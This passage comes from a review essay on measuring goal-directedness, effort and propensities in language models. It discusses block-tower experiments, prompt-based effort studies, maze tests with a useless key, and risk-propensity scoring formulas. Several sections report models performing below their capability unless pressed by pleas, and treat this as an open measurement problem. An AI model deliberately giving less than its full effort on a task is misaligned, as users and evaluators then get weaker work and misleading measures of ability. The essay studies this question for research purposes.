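A model can also do better than the simulation by measuring selectively. In one successful run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured all four blocks once, then measured only the two that seemed tallest three more times each. Its average number of measurements was low because it didn't remeasure the other two, so taking fewer measurements per block in the larger task isn't always a sign of low effort. Everitt and colleagues reply that most models didn't end up with the best towers, so selective measuring can't explain the whole drop.

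Combining subtasks may take skill too. A model could be good at measuring and good at building, but bad at deciding when to stop measuring and start building. It would then score below 1 even if it used both abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always came up with the right general approach. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model comes up with may not be the best.

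The researchers also tested whether long conversations made the models perform worse. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, at least as long as the full task would have been. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in performance. But because the researchers chose each step, the test can't rule out that the models were bad at deciding what to do next.

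The effect of encouragement is better evidence that the models were not fully using their capabilities, since "really go for it" doesn't teach a model how to stack blocks. The phrase might still have worked as a hint that the task called for more measurements.

It can also be unclear what the model took the goal to be. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by Rajcic and Søgaard, argues that behavioural measures have trouble with goals that are coarse or underspecified. When Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, it had described its goal as building "two towers of roughly equal height". One measurement per block may be enough to make the heights roughly equal.

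### Do models try their hardest on subtasks?

The ceiling is only right if the model did its best on the subtasks. A model that makes equally little effort on the subtasks and the full task gets a perfect score. For example, suppose a model could build towers averaging 18 centimetres but always measures carelessly, so that its simulated ceiling and its actual towers are both 17. It scores 2/2 = 1, when the correct score is 2/3.

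Everitt and colleagues assume that small subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. They argue that the results support this, because otherwise the models would have scored 1 or the drop would have been due to the length of the conversation. That reasoning shows at most that models try harder on subtasks than on full tasks, and they could do so without trying as hard as they can on the subtasks.

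The data suggest that some models didn't use their full ability on the subtasks. In one height estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings, averaged them and submitted 9.26 centimetres for a block that was 9.46 centimetres high. It was lucky to get that close, because the typical error with three readings is about 0.55 centimetres. With 25 readings, the typical error would have been 0.19 centimetres, and the model could have taken that many because there was no limit. Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings in this subtask as another measure of goal-directedness, and it puts the models in nearly the same order as their main scores. But if less goal-directed models take fewer readings when measuring is all they have to do, their errors on the subtask reflect low effort as well as low skill.

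This brings back the circularity in the conditional account of capability, under which a model can do whatever it would reliably do if it tried. We need a model's ceiling to tell whether it tried on the full task, but to know the ceiling, we need to know whether it tried on the subtask. Splitting the subtask into smaller ones raises the same question again. If a model slacks on subtasks, its estimated ceiling will be too low and its score too high, so this error can't explain a score below 1. It mainly undermines high scores and comparisons between models.

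Experiments on newer models confirm that effort on a stand-alone task can be well below the maximum. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate from Chinese. In some prompts, they stressed how important it was to do well. A panel of language models compared the texts without knowing which prompt had produced them. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the text written after the plea 77 percent of the time, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea also made the texts longer, by about 17 words for essays and 66 for incident reports, and the panel tended to prefer longer texts. Some of the improvement may therefore be padding, though the translations also became more fluent.

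Zhou and Ackerman found that promising language models an outcome they preferred did little to improve their writing. They first inferred each model's preferences among outcomes, such as saving lives in one country rather than another, from its choices between pairs. The resulting rankings predicted 94 percent of further choices. The researchers then told the models that a winning text would bring about a particular outcome. Texts written for a high-ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one only 51 percent of the time. Attaching a harmful outcome to winning lowered the win rate to about 40 percent against texts written with no outcome attached.

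*Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that verbal offers of money had no detectable effect on 23 models doing eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort. As with the Shanghai students, the models could have been doing their best already, or they could have placed no value on the money. Zhou and Ackerman's results make the second explanation more plausible, because a direct request improved work that a promised reward had failed to improve.

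Discouragement has a more reliable effect than encouragement. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of prompt on five models, most about as old as those in the block experiments. Calling a task meaningless or futile reduced effort and performance in all five models, while prompts meant to motivate had mixed effects. The models also rated their own motivation, and the ratings separated into a "want" factor (interest, value and challenge) and an "able" factor (mastery and lack of fear). But the two factors had a correlation of 0.66, so asking a model how motivated it is doesn't cleanly separate wanting to do a task from being able to do it.

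Researchers would get a better ceiling by testing each subtask with several prompts and using the best result. They would also have to choose how much reasoning to allow, since many models now have a setting for it. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), models often solve more tasks in total at higher settings but fail some that they solve at lower ones, so no single setting gives the ceiling for every task. If a user has chosen a low setting, the model's brief reasoning is not evidence that it didn't care about the task.

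### Moving the goal without making it harder to reach

Researchers can avoid having to measure skill by changing the task in ways that shouldn't affect how much skill it needs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model sees a text map of a maze and moves one square at a time towards a goal. Its skill is clearly limited, since the share of its moves that were on a shortest path fell from 97 percent in 7 by 7 mazes to 79 percent in 15 by 15 mazes.

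The researchers made four new versions of each of 300 mazes by reflecting it, rotating it, flipping it along the diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. The new versions had the same size, walls and distance to the goal. Neither the success rate nor the share of optimal moves changed significantly, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.95.

This design addresses one condition for separating goals from skills, which is that ability should stay the same when the analyst moves the reward. It could expose an agent like the one in CoinRun, which had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. But the test is for a consistent change across all 300 pairs, and a habit of moving right might not produce one. If the goal was on the right in half the original mazes, the habit would help in those and hurt in their reflections. In the other half, it would hurt in the originals and help in the reflections,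 so the differences would cancel out. Comparing mazes with the goal on the right to mazes with the goal on the left would be more informative.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues also added a key to some of the mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Fewer than 3 percent of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 percent of those were towards the key. This is limited evidence of a strong attraction to the key, because there were few such moves and about half of all possible moves in open space bring an agent closer to any given object.

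A third maze had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. This is the cleanest choice in the study, because both paths were available and their length can't explain the preference. If the model would otherwise have used each path half the time, 67 percent in about a hundred runs is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers didn't report how often it took the same path without the key. They say the key lowered the success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 percent, but that difference could easily be chance.

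Even a real attraction to the key may come from a false belief. The prompt explained that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door, so a model that did not read the map closely might have fetched the key in case there was a door. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which could affect either what it expects or what it pursues. Mazes whose prompt says that the key is useless would help distinguish these two effects.

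To learn how GPT-OSS-20B represented the maze, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore reflect a failure to perceive the maze correctly rather than a lack of motivation.

The reconstruction is only a rough guide to the model's beliefs. It identified about 70 to 75 percent of squares correctly, and the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one. Some wrong moves would look right by chance on an inaccurate map. When the researchers altered the internal activity at any single layer, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. Only changing all the layers at once had an effect.

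Arghal and colleagues had also planned to hide parts of the maze, but GPT-OSS-20B kept backtracking, walking into walls and heading towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. The researchers dropped these mazes because they couldn't tell a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness. Models in the block experiments also fell short most often when gathering information, so a separate measure of skill may be most needed there.

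### When more is not always better

More skill rarely hurts, but a tendency such as caution can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use this difference to model the two separately. They start from a standard formula in educational testing, in which a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(a(θ − b)). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, and a controls how steeply. For a propensity, such as risk aversion, each question has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the probability of success is

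A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The first curve lowers the result when there is too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when there is too much. The factor A scales the result so that it reaches 1 halfway between the limits, and the slope is steeper for narrow ranges. If u goes to infinity, no amount of the propensity is too much, and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

One of the questions offers a researcher $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2 percent chance of $515. The right answer is the certain $500, since the gamble is worth only $387 on average. On a scale from −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely risk-averse), a language model that labelled the questions gave this one a range of −1 to +3. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives a model at +1 a 100 percent chance of answering correctly, a model at −1 a 54 percent chance and a model at −3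 a 4 percent chance. It also gives a model at +3 only a 54 percent chance, although an extremely cautious chooser would surely take the $500, so the version with no upper limit makes more sense for questions like this.

If a task requires both skill and the right propensity, a model that often fails may lack either one. The same ambiguity arose with the agent that chose between two targets. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to avoid it by writing questions easy enough that every answer should be feasible, rather than by measuring ability separately.

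They tested twelve models on four propensities, using seven system prompts that asked for anything from an extreme bias in one direction to an extreme bias in the other. For most models, the estimated propensity followed the instructions closely, with correlations above 0.9. This shows that the scale responds to changes in behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how the models behave without instructions, because the prompts spelled out how to answer. For example, the prompt for strong risk aversion told the model to take the safe option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much.

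The exceptions show that skill still has some influence. Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, stayed on the cautious side when prompts told it to give opinions beyond its expertise. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can't say whether it resisted the prompts or couldn't follow them. Without instructions, the same model's choices were by far the most risk-seeking, at −2.79. It may prefer risk, or it may be bad at comparing a gamble with a sure sum.

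The researchers then tried to predict which questions a model would get right in ordinary benchmarks. They compared predictions based on 18 kinds of ability each question requires with predictions that also used the propensity ranges. They measured the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. On benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, adding the ranges raised this chance by 0.019 on average (p = 0.007), and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could be chance. Even the larger gain doesn't show that propensities caused the failures, because the ranges are labels on the questions and could reflect some aspect of difficulty that the 18 abilities miss.

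### A larger set of questions

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended this approach to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, altruism and need for power. One language model wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended range of levels, and another judged the range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2 percent.

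Being one level off matters, because each question is meant to separate two neighbouring levels. Agreement was worst for ranges that ended at 0, where only about 8 percent matched exactly. These questions should distinguish a slight bias from none, and we would expect a slight bias in most models that nobody has told to be biased. Romero and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for the right range, and they don't estimate any AI system's propensities.

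The definition of each range assumes a chooser with no other biases and no capability limits that affect the decision. Researchers could check part of this assumption because each question has three options, one of which is wrong for reasons unrelated to the propensity. A biased but competent model should never pick that option. The estimation method records only whether an answer was right, but counting how often a model picked that option would roughly measure how often it misunderstood the question.
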